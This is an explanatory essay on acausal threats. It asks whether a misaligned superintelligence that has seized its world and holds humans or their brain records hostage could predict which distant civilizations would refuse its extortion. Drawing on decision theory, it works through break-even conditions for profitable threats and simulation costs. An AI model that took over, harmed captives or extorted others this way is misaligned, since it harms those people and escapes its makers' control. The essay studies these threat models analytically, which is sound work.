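# Can a Superintelligence Predict Whether a Distant Civilization Would Refuse Its Threats?

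## Threats between civilizations that can never meet

An acausal threat is a threat aimed at an agent that the threatener can neither contact nor affect, so it works only if the target infers it by reasoning about the threatener. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and people who think about advanced AI have argued over it mostly in forum posts and comments. They worry that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might hold humans captive and adopt a policy of harming them unless civilizations elsewhere meet its demands. On the usual account, a civilization that would refuse is safe from such threats, because threatening it would use some of the AI's resources and gain it nothing. This protection depends on the AI knowing about the refusal in advance. If the AI wrongly expects the civilization to give in, humans suffer and the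 demands still go unmet.

### The hostage scenario

In this scenario, a species builds a misaligned AI, one whose goals its makers would reject, and the AI takes over their world. The makers may be humans on Earth or something much like them. The AI has no particular wish to hurt them, but it has no use for them either. It keeps some of them alive, or stores records of their brains detailed enough to run them later as software.

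A second civilization elsewhere faced the same danger and survived. It built an AI that shares its values, which now manages the resources of a great many stars. Its people care about captives like these, even though they will never meet one. LessWrong's *acausal trade*, a reference page on a forum that hosts much of this debate, defends such concern as realistic because people already care about strangers in distant countries, the long dead, and things that may never have existed.

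No signal can pass between the two civilizations. They may be so far apart that light from one never reaches the other, or they may be in separate branches of the quantum multiverse. Since neither has direct evidence of the other, each has to infer from general facts about how intelligence tends to develop that something like the other probably exists. According to LessWrong, each then scales its effort to that probability.

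The second civilization cannot send resources across the gap either, so it would give in to the threat by using some of its own territory as the AI would have wished. In the standard example, the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and the civilization might make a planet's worth of them in a region the AI will never see. The scenario therefore requires an AI whose goals extend to places it cannot observe, since an AI that cares only about its own sensor readings would gain nothing.

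Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a friendlier arrangement with the same structure. A civilization that has solved alignment would simulate young AIs that have just seized their worlds, and give ten real planets to each one that leaves its humans in peace. A misaligned AI that cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation then has a reason to spare the humans it controls, because it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is not. Matolcsi regards this as basically the same thing as acausal trade, and denies that it threatens the AI, since for most goals the AI would be glad that the simulations exist. However, an AI that expects a reward for sparing humans has also learned that someone values them, and it could try to demand something in return for not hurting them.

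*Factors of extortion scenarios*, a post on the conditions under which extortion works, distinguishes trade from extortion by comparing each with a default, roughly what each agent would have done if it were only pursuing its own goals. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while extortion means threatening to leave the other party worse off than the default unless it hands something over. By that test, an AI that would otherwise have killed the humans for their raw materials is trading if it accepts a planet in exchange for letting them live. It is extorting them if it demands the planet by threatening to spend resources on tormenting them, which it would otherwise have no reason to do. The post describes the notion of a default as vague, and some cases will fall in between. Still, a civilization could sensibly accept trades and refuse extortion, and extortion is what matters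 here.

### How a choice can depend on a prediction

Newcomb's problem is the simplest case of the kind of dependence that could let a threat influence someone even though nobody delivers it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits the problem to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and she has already left.

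Agents that take one box receive $990,000 on average, and agents that take both receive $11,000. Yet when an agent chooses, the million is already there or missing, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. This conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because at these stakes one-boxers receive more on average if she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The prediction matches the choice because the predictor worked out beforehand what the agent's way of deciding would produce, not because the choice affects the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe, which both give 7,336 for 6,288 plus 1,048 despite having no contact and no common builder. The predictor does not have to reason as the agent does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) requires only that the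 agent's decision function be an input to the predictor's.

The hostage scenario involves two such predictions. The target has to predict whether this sort of AI would harm its captives if nobody met its demands, and the AI has to predict whether this sort of civilization would meet them. Neither can check its prediction. *"Fully" acausal trade* distinguishes a game against one's own copy in the next room, where the players interact after deciding, from a game against a copy in another universe, where they never interact. Hostage-taking across an unbridgeable distance is the second kind, so the AI never sees its demands met and can only infer whether they have been.

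Predictions like these require a great deal of knowledge about another mind, and the standard reassurance to people worried about acausal extortion relies on this. A person today who vaguely imagines some future AI does not know it in enough detail for her choices to depend on what it would really do, so the AI has no reason to spend resources carrying out threats against her. This is a good argument about humans, but it depends on human limits. It does not apply here, because the target is a civilization with its own advanced AI, which could devote the output of whole stars to the question.

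Neither side ever responds to a message, so the outcome depends on each side's decision policy, the rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, including situations it never faces. A *payer* is a target whose policy is to give in to threats, and a *refuser* is a target whose policy is not to. A civilization can be a refuser for billions of years without anyone ever threatening it, which is what one should expect on the usual account.

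Logical decision theory is the family of theories built on this way of thinking, in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed one member, functional decision theory. In their preferred version, the agent selects a whole policy, a mapping from observations to actions. The two older rivals are causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers what its act would cause, and takes both boxes because no act can change their contents. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news, and takes one box. A functional decision theorist also takes one box, reasoning that if her procedure outputs "one box", a competent predictor will have foreseen it. This requires her to consider what would follow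 if her procedure, a fixed piece of mathematics, gave an answer that it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfying account of how to do this.

### Why refusal might protect hostages

One of their examples applies almost directly to hostages. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program, which she can't stop once it starts, that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once they receive the blackmail letter, followers of causal and evidential decision theory compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pay. The blackmailer predicts this, so she blackmails them. She doesn't blackmail a follower of functional decision theory, because she predicts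 that he would refuse to pay even after receiving the letter.

If the blackmailer is the misaligned AI, harming the captives takes resources it could use to make paperclips, so doing so is worthwhile only if the threatened party gives in. An AI that knows a refuser will never give in has no reason to adopt a policy of harming captives if that refuser doesn't give in, and the captives are better off as a result. On this view, refusing is the most useful thing the refuser can do for them, at least against threats. It doesn't help captives whom the AI would kill anyway for its own purposes.

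The argument depends on the blackmailer's accuracy, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. On their figures, refusing is the better policy only if she mistakes refusers for payers less than once in a thousand times. When she does make that mistake, refusal looks perverse, because the victim has received a real letter and gives up a million to save a thousand. The hostage version of this is an *executed threat*, in which the threatener carries out the harm because the target did not pay. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of the theory, traces the whole proposal to the intuition that philosophers have misjudged such cases, and that a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how well it serves the agent who has it. Someone who rejects that standard will think the refuser should pay once the threat is real. But an agent that would pay at that point was a payer all along, and a good predictor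 would have treated it as one.

Better prediction does not obviously favour the target, though. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might make no threat. According to the post, it is just as plausible at first sight that the threatener verifiably commits to following through and the target, foreseeing this, gives in. The post identifies no clear solution even in this idealized case. It also reports an argument that when one side predicts much better than the other, the worse predictor benefits, because it can make commitments that the better predictor can verify and must take as given. Research on commitment races examines who commits first when agents gain by committing before they learn what others have committed to.

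### When a threat is worth making

So far the AI has known for certain whether the target would pay. Now suppose it has only a probability. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion post to *Factors*, gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Alice ends with $11,000 if Bob pays, $9,500 if he refuses and she presses the button, and $10,000 if she makes no threat.

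Alice thus stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500. The post takes the ratio of these, which is 2, as a measure of how attractive the threat is to her. A break-even probability, the chance of payment above which a threat is worth its expected cost, follows from the same figures. Write *G* for what the threatener gains from payment, *C* for what it costs to carry out the threat, and *p* for the probability that the target pays. The threat yields *G* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth making when

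*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

For Alice this is 500/1,500, or one third, so the threat can be worth making even if she thinks Bob will probably refuse. If she puts his chance of paying at 40%, she expects to gain $400 and lose $300, for a net gain of $100.

The formula assumes that Alice would press the button if Bob refused. This is a substantial assumption, because pressing it would then cost her $500 and gain her nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that a threatener who follows causal decision theory might be unable to commit to pressing it, in which case Bob could ignore her. An acausal threatener must have a policy of carrying out threats that have failed, and the target must be able to tell that it does.

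Changing the stakes greatly changes the break-even probability. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* considers a button that costs Alice $5,000, in which case she would need Bob to pay with a probability above five sixths. The post separately varies the demand. Bob is much more likely to pay if Alice asks for only $10, since refusing would risk everything over a small sum, but she would have to be 98% sure of him. Asking for $9,000 lowers the break-even probability to about 5%, but gives Bob almost no reason to prefer paying to refusing. The post leaves open how an extortionist would strike this balance.

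Retaliation also raises the probability of payment that a threatener needs to break even. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob acquires a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to press it in response to hers, a failed threat costs her $2,500 and the break-even probability rises from a third to about 71%. Civilizations that cannot meet cannot retaliate directly, and according to LessWrong they also lack reputation and outside enforcement. An AI whose threat fails may therefore lose little more than the resources it takes to hurt the captives, which could be very small compared with the planets it demands. If those resources were worth a thousandth of the planets, the AI would break even at a payment probability of about 0.1%, and a refuser would be safe only if the AI were more than 99.9% certain that it would refuse.

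### Two ways for the AI to be wrong

The AI can misjudge a target in either direction, and for the captives the two mistakes are nothing alike.

| | The AI expects payment | The AI expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **The target is a payer** | The AI threatens, the target pays, and the captives go unharmed | The AI makes no threat and misses a payment it could have had |
| **The target is a refuser** | False alarm: the AI threatens, the target does not pay, and the AI harms the captives | The AI makes no threat, and the captives go unharmed |

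An AI that mistakes a payer for a refuser loses some income but harms no hostage. The opposite mistake, a *false alarm*, leads it to carry out a threat. A prediction method could therefore be wrong often and still be safe for the hostages, if nearly all its mistakes were of the first kind. Overall accuracy, the figure given for Newcomb's predictor, does little to distinguish the two kinds of mistake.

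A false alarm, in which the AI mistakes a refuser for a payer, causes harm when the AI commits itself to a threat based on an early estimate, then reasons further and concludes that the target didn't pay. The AI never sees whether the target paid, so if it never revised its estimate, it would believe it had been paid and would have no reason to hurt anybody. A patient AI could do the further reasoning before making any threats, and then threaten nobody it had found to be a refuser.

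Even an AI that reasons well can raise false alarms. Suppose that Alice faces ten Bobs, gives each a 40% chance of paying, and is right on average. She threatens all ten. Four pay her a total of $4,000, and she spends $3,000 ruining the other six, which leaves her $1,000 ahead. She made no error that more careful use of her evidence would have corrected. The six refusers suffered because she could not tell them from the four payers and because, at these stakes, she gained more by threatening the doubtful cases than by leaving them alone.

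## The view that a superintelligence would rarely misjudge a refuser

Alice ruined six Bobs because she could not tell them from the four who would pay. Many people who have thought about acausal threats doubt that a superintelligence would often have this problem. They argue that it loses by threatening refusers, that it could work out who refuses from general principles, that it can leave doubtful cases alone, and that it has a very long time to think. These arguments rest on different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

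### Carrying out a failed threat is a waste

Suppose that harming captives has some downside for the AI, that the AI does not value the harm for its own sake, and that the harm brings it no other benefit once a target has refused. Then harming captives because it mistook a refuser for a target that would give in leaves the AI worse off by its own standards, so it has a reason to predict refusals correctly.

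Derek Parfit set out much of this logic in 1984. He imagined people who can see one another's dispositions, including threat-fulfillers, who always carry out their threats, and threat-ignorers, who never give in to any. A threat-fulfiller leaves a threat-ignorer alone, for the same reason that the blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example leaves a refuser alone. In Parfit's story, a threat-fulfiller with a bomb enslaves his companion on a desert island, and the companion frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. The man with the bomb then briefly forgets this, demands a coconut, and blows them both up when his companion refuses. People who trust a superintelligence's predictions think it would not have such lapses.

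Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, considers threats that humans might make against an AI. Some people hope that humans could control a misaligned AI by threatening to run many copies of it, if humanity survives, and give those copies low rewards unless it shares its resources. Soares expects the AI to ignore the threat, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them. He argues that humans could sway the AI only if they would spend resources punishing it even after recognizing that it never gives in. If they make the threat only because it might work, the AI has no reason to yield. Soares strongly suspects this, given the mix of agents that really exists, but he allows that the AI might give in if nothing else it could ever meet would have an incentive to exploit that.

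If Soares is right, a misaligned superintelligence is probably a refuser itself, and it would understand from its own case why threats against refusers fail. Refusers would also have good reason to make their decision-making as easy to follow as they can, because misjudging a refuser hurts both sides. This only helps if civilizations that would give in can't convincingly imitate refusers.

One problem with the argument from waste is that a failed threat may not be a pure loss. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can signal ruthlessness and make later threats more credible, though it adds that such signals would probably be bad for the threatener in most cases. Distant civilizations never see the signal, but they can reason about the policy behind it. If an AI spared its captives whenever it concluded that a target had refused, targets would have less reason to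 give in. Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies how conflict between advanced AIs might arise, argues more generally that although a conflict always looks wasteful afterwards, an agent that is uncertain about its opponent may still find the risk worthwhile beforehand.

The other problem is that the AI may have little incentive to be right. If Alice is about to threaten Bob, a perfectly reliable report on him is worth at most $500 to her, since that is all she can lose by threatening him wrongly. The report is worth less if he may well pay. An AI that would otherwise threaten a civilization has no reason to use more resources on checking it than it would use to harm the captives. If the harm takes a thousandth of the resources the AI demands, then failing to threaten a civilization that would give in loses the AI a thousand times as much as threatening one that would refuse. The AI would still prefer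 to be right about refusers, but it would not put much effort into any one of them, so it needs a way to predict them that takes few resources.

### Refusal may be simple enough to derive

A superintelligence may be able to predict refusal without simulating the civilization, just as a person can know what a distant calculator shows by doing the sum themselves. The policy is short (never hand anything over because of a threat), and so is the reason for it (agents that give in attract threats). If every sufficiently capable agent would find that reason, accept it and act on it, the AI could predict that a civilization managing thousands of stars will refuse, even if it knew nothing about that civilization's biology or history. It could use the same reasoning for every target.

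The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch defends a broader claim of this kind, which he calls *acausal normalcy*. In the usual account of acausal trade, one civilization simulates a second, which simulates the first simulating it, and so on. Critch argues that civilizations could reach agreement with much less computation by writing out arguments or proofs about each other, because a proof can refer to itself without an infinite regress. He also thinks that bargains between particular pairs of civilizations matter less than norms that many civilizations could work out independently, much as moral philosophers on Earth have tried to.

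His main example of how such reasoning can avoid a regress is a result called Payor's Lemma. Write ☐*x* for "*x* is provable". The lemma says that if one can prove

☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x*,

then one can prove *x*. The proof takes six lines. Whatever *x* is, it implies the weaker statement ☐*x* → *x*, so a proof of *x* would yield a proof of that statement too. In symbols, ☐*x* → ☐(☐*x* → *x*). Joining this to the premise gives ☐*x* → *x*. One has now proved ☐*x* → *x*, so one can also prove that it is provable, which is ☐(☐*x* → *x*). The premise then gives *x*.

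Let *x* be the statement that a group of civilizations all follow some norm. The premise is then that they are disposed to follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of their following it would make them follow it. The lemma shows that civilizations with this disposition do follow the norm, and that none of them has to simulate any other. It does not show which norm they would choose, because the proof works just as well for "we pay" as for "we refuse threats". The case for refusal in particular has to come from the premise, which requires explaining why civilizations would be disposed to adopt that norm.

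Critch's own candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, by which he means anything from a cell membrane to a national border. One is that distant civilizations should get each other's consent before filling each other's surroundings with copies of themselves. A norm against extortion would fit well with these, though he does not derive one. He expects civilizations to disagree internally about what the norms are, and strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. Discovering them would be enough to protect the hostages, because a misaligned AI can ignore a norm against extortion and still predict that its targets will follow a norm of refusing it.

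Yudkowsky gives a more specific reason to expect capable agents to handle threats well. He considers the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and his opponent demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the opponent would expect slightly less than $5 and would do better asking for $5. Committing to the demand earlier would not help the opponent, because Yudkowsky would respond the same way whenever the opponent committed. He concludes that only agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed get into ruinous races to commit.

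The same method works for threats. A target can give in with a probability just below the threatener's break-even point, so that the threat isn't worth making. For Alice's $500 button, that means paying slightly less than one time in three. If the AI would lose a thousandth as much by carrying out the threat as it would gain from the target giving in, the target would give in less than about one time in a thousand, which is almost the same as always refusing. An AI that understood this could tell that no threat against the target would be profitable on average, without knowing what the target would do on a particular occasion.

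Yudkowsky says that he was describing properties a solution should have, not presenting a full theory, and agrees that there is a structural problem he does not know how to solve. Wei Dai, who devised an early logical decision theory, has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and finds it hard to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general rule. An AI that expects other agents to have found the right policy is therefore assuming that they have solved a problem the theory's inventors have not yet solved.

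### Would capable agents converge?

DiGiovanni argues that two agents may endorse the same decision theory and still decide differently, because neither can compute exactly what the theory recommends. They may start from different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. They may also model the problem differently, for instance by disagreeing about which other agents matter, or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways.

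DiGiovanni accepts that, for many problems, agents should come to use the best procedure as they improve. But in bargaining, he says, the problem comes from other agents, so which procedure works best depends on which agents one meets. Two AIs could both learn well from experience and still adopt different policies if one's early rivals mostly backed down and the other's mostly fought. He also doubts that competition would favour logical decision theory. He cites work on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, which found that under certain assumptions one common class of methods can only settle on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

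In the hostage scenario, two competent followers of logical decision theory might respond differently to the same threat. One refuses because it believes that most threateners would notice its refusal and leave it alone. The other gives in because it believes that most threateners have already committed to carrying out their threats whatever it does, so refusing would deter few of them. Soares's account allows for this, since he stresses that such an agent's behaviour depends on the whole range of situations it expects to face. To predict a target's response, the AI would need to know what the target believes about threateners in general, which is much harder to derive than the basic argument for refusing.

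Defenders of convergence can fairly reply that DiGiovanni is mainly attacking a different claim. He asks whether agents dividing something between them would settle on compatible demands. There are many plausible ideas of a fair share, and two agents that are each slightly too greedy end up in conflict. Refusing a threat doesn't require agreement on a number, so two civilizations with quite different priors can both refuse. Their differences matter only if they are large enough to change whether a civilization refuses. The AI also doesn't need to think like its target to predict it, just as a chess player can foresee a beginner's blunder without sharing the beginner's habits.

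The targets do not need to share a decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that a follower of causal decision theory can commit in advance to whatever policy it expects to serve it best, including resisting exploitation. He uses this to argue that logical decision theory has no special competitive advantage. It is also encouraging for the hostages, because agents with different decision theories could all end up refusing, as long as they think about threats early enough.

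This reply does not settle what counts as a threat. The boundary between extortion and trade depends on a default that is often vague, so two civilizations might apply the same rule differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who described commitment races in *The Commitment Races problem*, has considered an agent with a firm rule against being exploited. The agent applies the rule with a classifier, a part of its mind that judges whether a situation is exploitation. A cleverer opponent could search for exploitative demands that the classifier lets through. Kokotajlo thinks good design might largely solve this, for instance by making the classifier count the search itself as exploitation. For the AI holding captives, though, the promising targets are the borderline cases, in which a civilization that refuses plain threats might still give in. The AI's predictions are also most likely to be wrong in these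 cases.

Advanced civilizations also may not have reasoned their way to a policy on threats at all. Wei Dai notes that humans are bad at resisting threats. Governments quite often negotiate with terrorists, and people give in to empty threats. AI systems that learn from humans, or defer to them about threats, could end up no better. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to do much better than humans by default, though he too worries about systems that defer to people.

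These points favour a weaker form of convergence. An AI would have good grounds to expect most advanced civilizations to refuse a plain threat, because they can come to refuse in many different ways and the reason to refuse is easy to find, but much weaker grounds to be nearly certain that any particular civilization would.

### An AI that is unsure can make no threat

An AI may not need to be nearly certain whether a civilization would give in to its threats. If it cannot tell, it could leave the civilization alone, and then its ignorance would harm nobody. This argument assumes that the AI's estimates are calibrated, so that about 20% of the targets to which it assigns a 20% chance of giving in would do so. It also assumes that the break-even probability is high enough that a doubtful target falls below it.

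An AI could meet both conditions even if it were bad at telling targets apart. Suppose Alice now faces a hundred Bobs, twenty of whom would pay, and she knows nothing else about them. She gives each a 20% chance of paying. Her break-even probability is one third, so she threatens none of them, and all eighty refusers are safe. If she were overconfident and put the chance at 40%, she would threaten all hundred. She would collect $20,000 and spend $40,000 ruining refusers, for a net loss of $20,000. She has the same evidence in both cases, and only her calibration differs.

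More accurate predictions could make things worse for refusers, although perfect predictions would protect them all. If the calibrated Alice has a test that picks out all twenty payers but also ten of the refusers, she classifies ninety of the hundred people correctly, compared with eighty when she treated everyone as a refuser. Two thirds of the thirty people the test picks out will pay, which is well above her break-even point, so she threatens them all. She makes a profit of $15,000 and ruins ten refusers she would not have threatened without the test.

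The argument fails when threats take few resources to make and carry out. An AI that gains on average from any threat with more than about a 0.1% chance of success, as in the earlier example, might face a hundred civilizations of which only one would give in. If it couldn't tell which one, it would gain by threatening them all. Its 1% estimate for each would be perfectly calibrated, yet captives would suffer because of the ninety-nine refusals. Declining to threaten in doubtful cases therefore makes sense only for an AI whose threats take many resources, since any other would need overwhelming evidence of refusal before it held back.

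### Time to gather overwhelming evidence

Soares thinks that a superintelligence could have overwhelming evidence about some questions of this sort. In an imagined exchange with a critic, he considers whether an AI might give humans a single star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources it could reach, in case they had released it only because they correctly foresaw that it would reward them. He says the AI could push the probability of such foresight below 10⁻²⁴. He puts the evidence required at about 75 coin tosses' worth (the exact figure is nearer 80) and considers that feasible for a mind willing to use a star's resources on the question.

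If the AI could be as sure about distant refusers as it is about the humans in Soares's example, even threats that took very few resources would not be worth making. But the AI can examine those humans' records, see where they failed to look, and scan their brains. It has no such evidence about a civilization it can never contact. It would have to reason about what sorts of civilizations exist and how they decide, and it is doubtful that any amount of computation could make it as certain that way.

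A superintelligence would at least have time to work out whether a civilization would refuse. The captives may be stored records, which keep indefinitely, and the target is not waiting for a message. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligence faces only two deadlines for making commitments. It should commit before it simulates other agents closely enough to learn what they have committed to, and before it has done so much computing that they can no longer simulate it and read its commitments. Neither deadline is urgent, according to the post, so the AI can think carefully about which threats would be worth making. In the post's central story, an AI punishes only civilizations that have not committed to refusing, because punishing the others would gain it nothing.

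The author first gave the proposed solution a 75% chance of working, then reported a potentially fatal flaw three days later. In the post's model, a target loses nothing by making an exception for threateners that committed before they could have known about the exception. But if targets make that exception, an agent can gain by committing before it could know about it, so agents are again under pressure to commit early.

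Extra time also helps the other side. Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that greater intelligence makes some tasks easier but not others. As a machine improves, it finds it easier to beat a human at Go but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto is discussing whether superintelligences could coordinate, but much the same applies to an AI predicting a civilization that has its own superintelligence. Refusers partly escape this problem because they want the AI to predict them correctly and can use their growing abilities to become easier to read, while civilizations that would give in have the opposite incentive.

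All of this assumes that the AI thinks before it fixes its policy, which it may not do. DiGiovanni observes that an AI could acquire enough power for its bargaining to matter without being an excellent bargainer. Soto suggests that a newly started general AI might know no more game theory than humans do now. It would have to guess whether to make most of its possible commitments at once or to think further and risk weakening its position. Yudkowsky replies that a rational agent should never need to avoid information, since it can always respond to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that what the earlier self would have wanted depends on its beliefs at the time, which may have been poor. For example, an AI that starts out convinced that most civilizations back down could consider an early, unconditional threat well worth the risk.

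Kokotajlo suggests that a young AI could avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might have committed to until it had found a bargaining policy with good properties. The arguments for reliable prediction are strongest for an AI that did this, because it would make its decision already understanding why refusers refuse, with a realistic idea of its own error rate and no earlier commitment preventing it from acting on either. But if an AI irrevocably fixes its threat policy in the same week it takes over its world, becoming a better predictor a million years later will not protect the people harmed under that policy.

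## The view that distant civilizations are too costly to simulate well

Even if the AI thinks for as long as it likes before it commits to a policy on threats, it still has to learn about civilizations that it can never observe. On one view, prediction fails because a faithful simulation would take more computation than the AI can spare, and a less demanding one would be unreliable. Much of the relevant argument is about trade between civilizations, and only some of it applies to threats.

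### What the AI would have to find out

The AI needs to know which civilizations exist, or at least how common each kind is. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, one reader imagined that ancient relatives of the crocodile had a 20% chance of eventually producing an aligned AI, in which case many versions of Earth's history would belong to their descendants. The AI also needs to know how each civilization developed, since its people's values presumably shaped the AI they built. It also needs to know what that second AI decided about threats, which may differ from what its makers would have chosen.

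A superintelligence could try to answer all of this by simulating whole histories. It would start with a young planet, or with a society that has just invented computers, let the simulated people build an AI, and see what policy that AI adopts. Running many simulations from different starting points would also show how often each kind of civilization arises. This method takes the most computation, and an early mistake can change everything that follows.

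A second method is to emulate only the decision-maker, the AI or group of people that set the target's policy. This leaves out billions of lives that may have no bearing on the decision. But the threatener has no copy of the decision-maker, so it would have to guess how the decision-maker thinks and what it knew when it decided, or simulate the history that produced it. Even a perfect emulation would not show that such a decision-maker exists anywhere.

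The AI could also reason statistically about classes of civilization. It might conclude, from general arguments and a sample of simulated histories, that 97% of the civilizations that survive the invention of AI refuse threats. This takes very little computation per civilization. But even if the estimate were exactly right, the AI might have no idea which 3% would give in.

### What a simulated history costs

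The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), estimates how much computation it would take to simulate human history. He wanted to show that an advanced civilization could run a great many simulations of its ancestors. He assumes that most of the computation would go into simulating brains, and estimates that one brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The low figure is extrapolated from the retina, because engineers have reproduced part of its function. The high figure is based on the number of synapses in the brain and how often they fire. He multiplies these rates by 100 billion people, 50 years per person and 30 million seconds per year.

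Bostrom gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his inputs multiply to about fifteen times as much. At the high end,

10¹¹ × 50 × (3 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10³⁷.

The slip does not affect his conclusion. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet, using designs engineers already understand, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the corrected high figure, this computer could simulate the mental life of everyone who has ever lived in about 15 microseconds.

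A threatener could therefore simulate a huge number of human-like histories. Suppose it wants to know whether fewer than one in a thousand civilizations of a certain kind would pay. If it ran 3,000 independent and accurate histories and none ended in payment, it could be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. On Bostrom's figures, the planetary computer could run the human part of all 3,000 histories in less than a twentieth of a second.

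The target's own computers are a much bigger problem. Bostrom notes that a simulation may have to represent computers down to their individual logic elements, because people can check the results that computers produce. He thinks this would take negligible computing power for the computers of his day, but that simulating machines might eventually take more than simulating brains. He also says that simulating even one "posthuman" civilization, meaning one with mature technology, might be "prohibitively expensive", and the target of an acausal threat would be a civilization of this kind.

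Bostrom's figures allow a rough estimate of the computation such a simulation would require, though he does not make one himself. If the target has just one planetary computer, every second it performs as many operations as about 67,000 complete human histories, even at his high estimate of the brain's processing power. Over a year, that adds up to about two trillion histories. A threatener with one equally fast computer would need about a year to repeat a year of the target's computation, and could do nothing else with the computer in the meantime. If it used 1% of the computer's capacity, it would need about a century. It might find shortcuts if the target's programs were wasteful, but a mature civilization would probably have removed most of the waste already. More computers would not always help, because some calculations have to be done one step at a time.

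Better technology does not solve this problem if both sides have it. Bostrom cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. At that limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth would perform about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second, roughly 10³³ times as many as Bostrom's planetary computer. A threatener with such a machine could replay a billion years of the planetary computer's work in far less than a second. But if the threatener can build one, the target presumably can too. Two civilizations with similar computing power cannot both simulate each other in full, at full speed, and still have capacity for anything else.

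The threatener only needs to simulate the computation that led to the target's policy on threats, not everything the target ever does. If the target settled on refusal after an hour of work by one planetary computer, a threatener that knew what to repeat could redo that work on an equal computer in about an hour. But if the target used most of its stars for a million years to decide, a threatener of similar size could not repeat the process without giving up most of its own plans. A civilization that wants others to foresee its refusal therefore has a reason to decide early and by a short calculation.

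### Why a convincing simulation can be wrong

Simulation fidelity is how closely a simulated agent's choices match those of the real one. Bostrom reduces the computing power his simulations need by setting a weaker standard, which is that the simulated people notice nothing strange. His simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely, and invent what a microscope shows when somebody looks through it. If a simulated person noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and try again. This would be enough to produce a believable history, but a threatener wants to know what real civilizations decide, and any detail it invents may lead to a different decision.

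A superintelligence would often have to invent the starting conditions for its simulation. If the target descends from the same species in another branch of the quantum multiverse, the AI can begin from its own world's records and the brains of its captives. It has to guess the geography and biology of a planet it has never seen, as well as everything that followed. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares compares a similar problem to working out where the particles are in a gas that started in one corner of a box and has bounced around for 13 billion years. Someone who knows how the gas started and measures its temperature and pressure today can describe many plausible arrangements of the particles, but still has no idea which one is real.

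Even with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, an AI could not reliably predict a civilization's policy if that policy depended on later accidents. Soares is fairly confident that quantum fluctuations can change which people are born, so a simulation that began fifty years before the first AI might produce different people. If a civilization refuses threats because of one influential philosopher, or because a particular company finished its AI a month before its rival, simulations from the same starting point would produce different policies. The AI could run more simulations to estimate how often each policy arises, but it would not learn which one the real civilization adopted.

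The AI could not get around this by trying every possibility. One hundred unknown yes-or-no facts allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and four hundred allow about 10¹²⁰. At Lloyd's limit, all the ordinary matter in the observable universe could perform that many operations in ten billion years, to within a factor of about ten. Even with all that matter and time, an AI that spent one operation on each combination could cover only about four hundred unknown facts.

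To save computation, the AI might use coarser models that replace individual people with averages, or the target's AI with a simpler one. But this may remove the detail that determines whether the target would refuse. For example, two nearly identical AIs could disagree about whether a demand counts as extortion, and a coarse model could easily lose that difference.

Coarse models may also be consistently wrong in one direction. The AI's best evidence about the people who built the target is probably its own captives, and, as Wei Dai points out, humans are bad at resisting threats. If the AI assumes that the target will behave as the captives would, and ignores centuries of later reflection by the target's people and their AI, it will expect targets to give in too often and will threaten some that would refuse. Running 3,000 histories with the same model would not reveal the mistake, because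 each history would contain it.

### Policies that survive a bad simulation

A policy is easy to predict if it stays the same across all the histories that the superintelligence cannot tell apart. For example, a civilization's religion might honour people who defied extortion, its game theorists might later recommend refusal for other reasons, and its AI might then work out the case for refusing independently. A simulation could get the leaders, the wars and the date of the first AI wrong and still correctly predict that this civilization would refuse.

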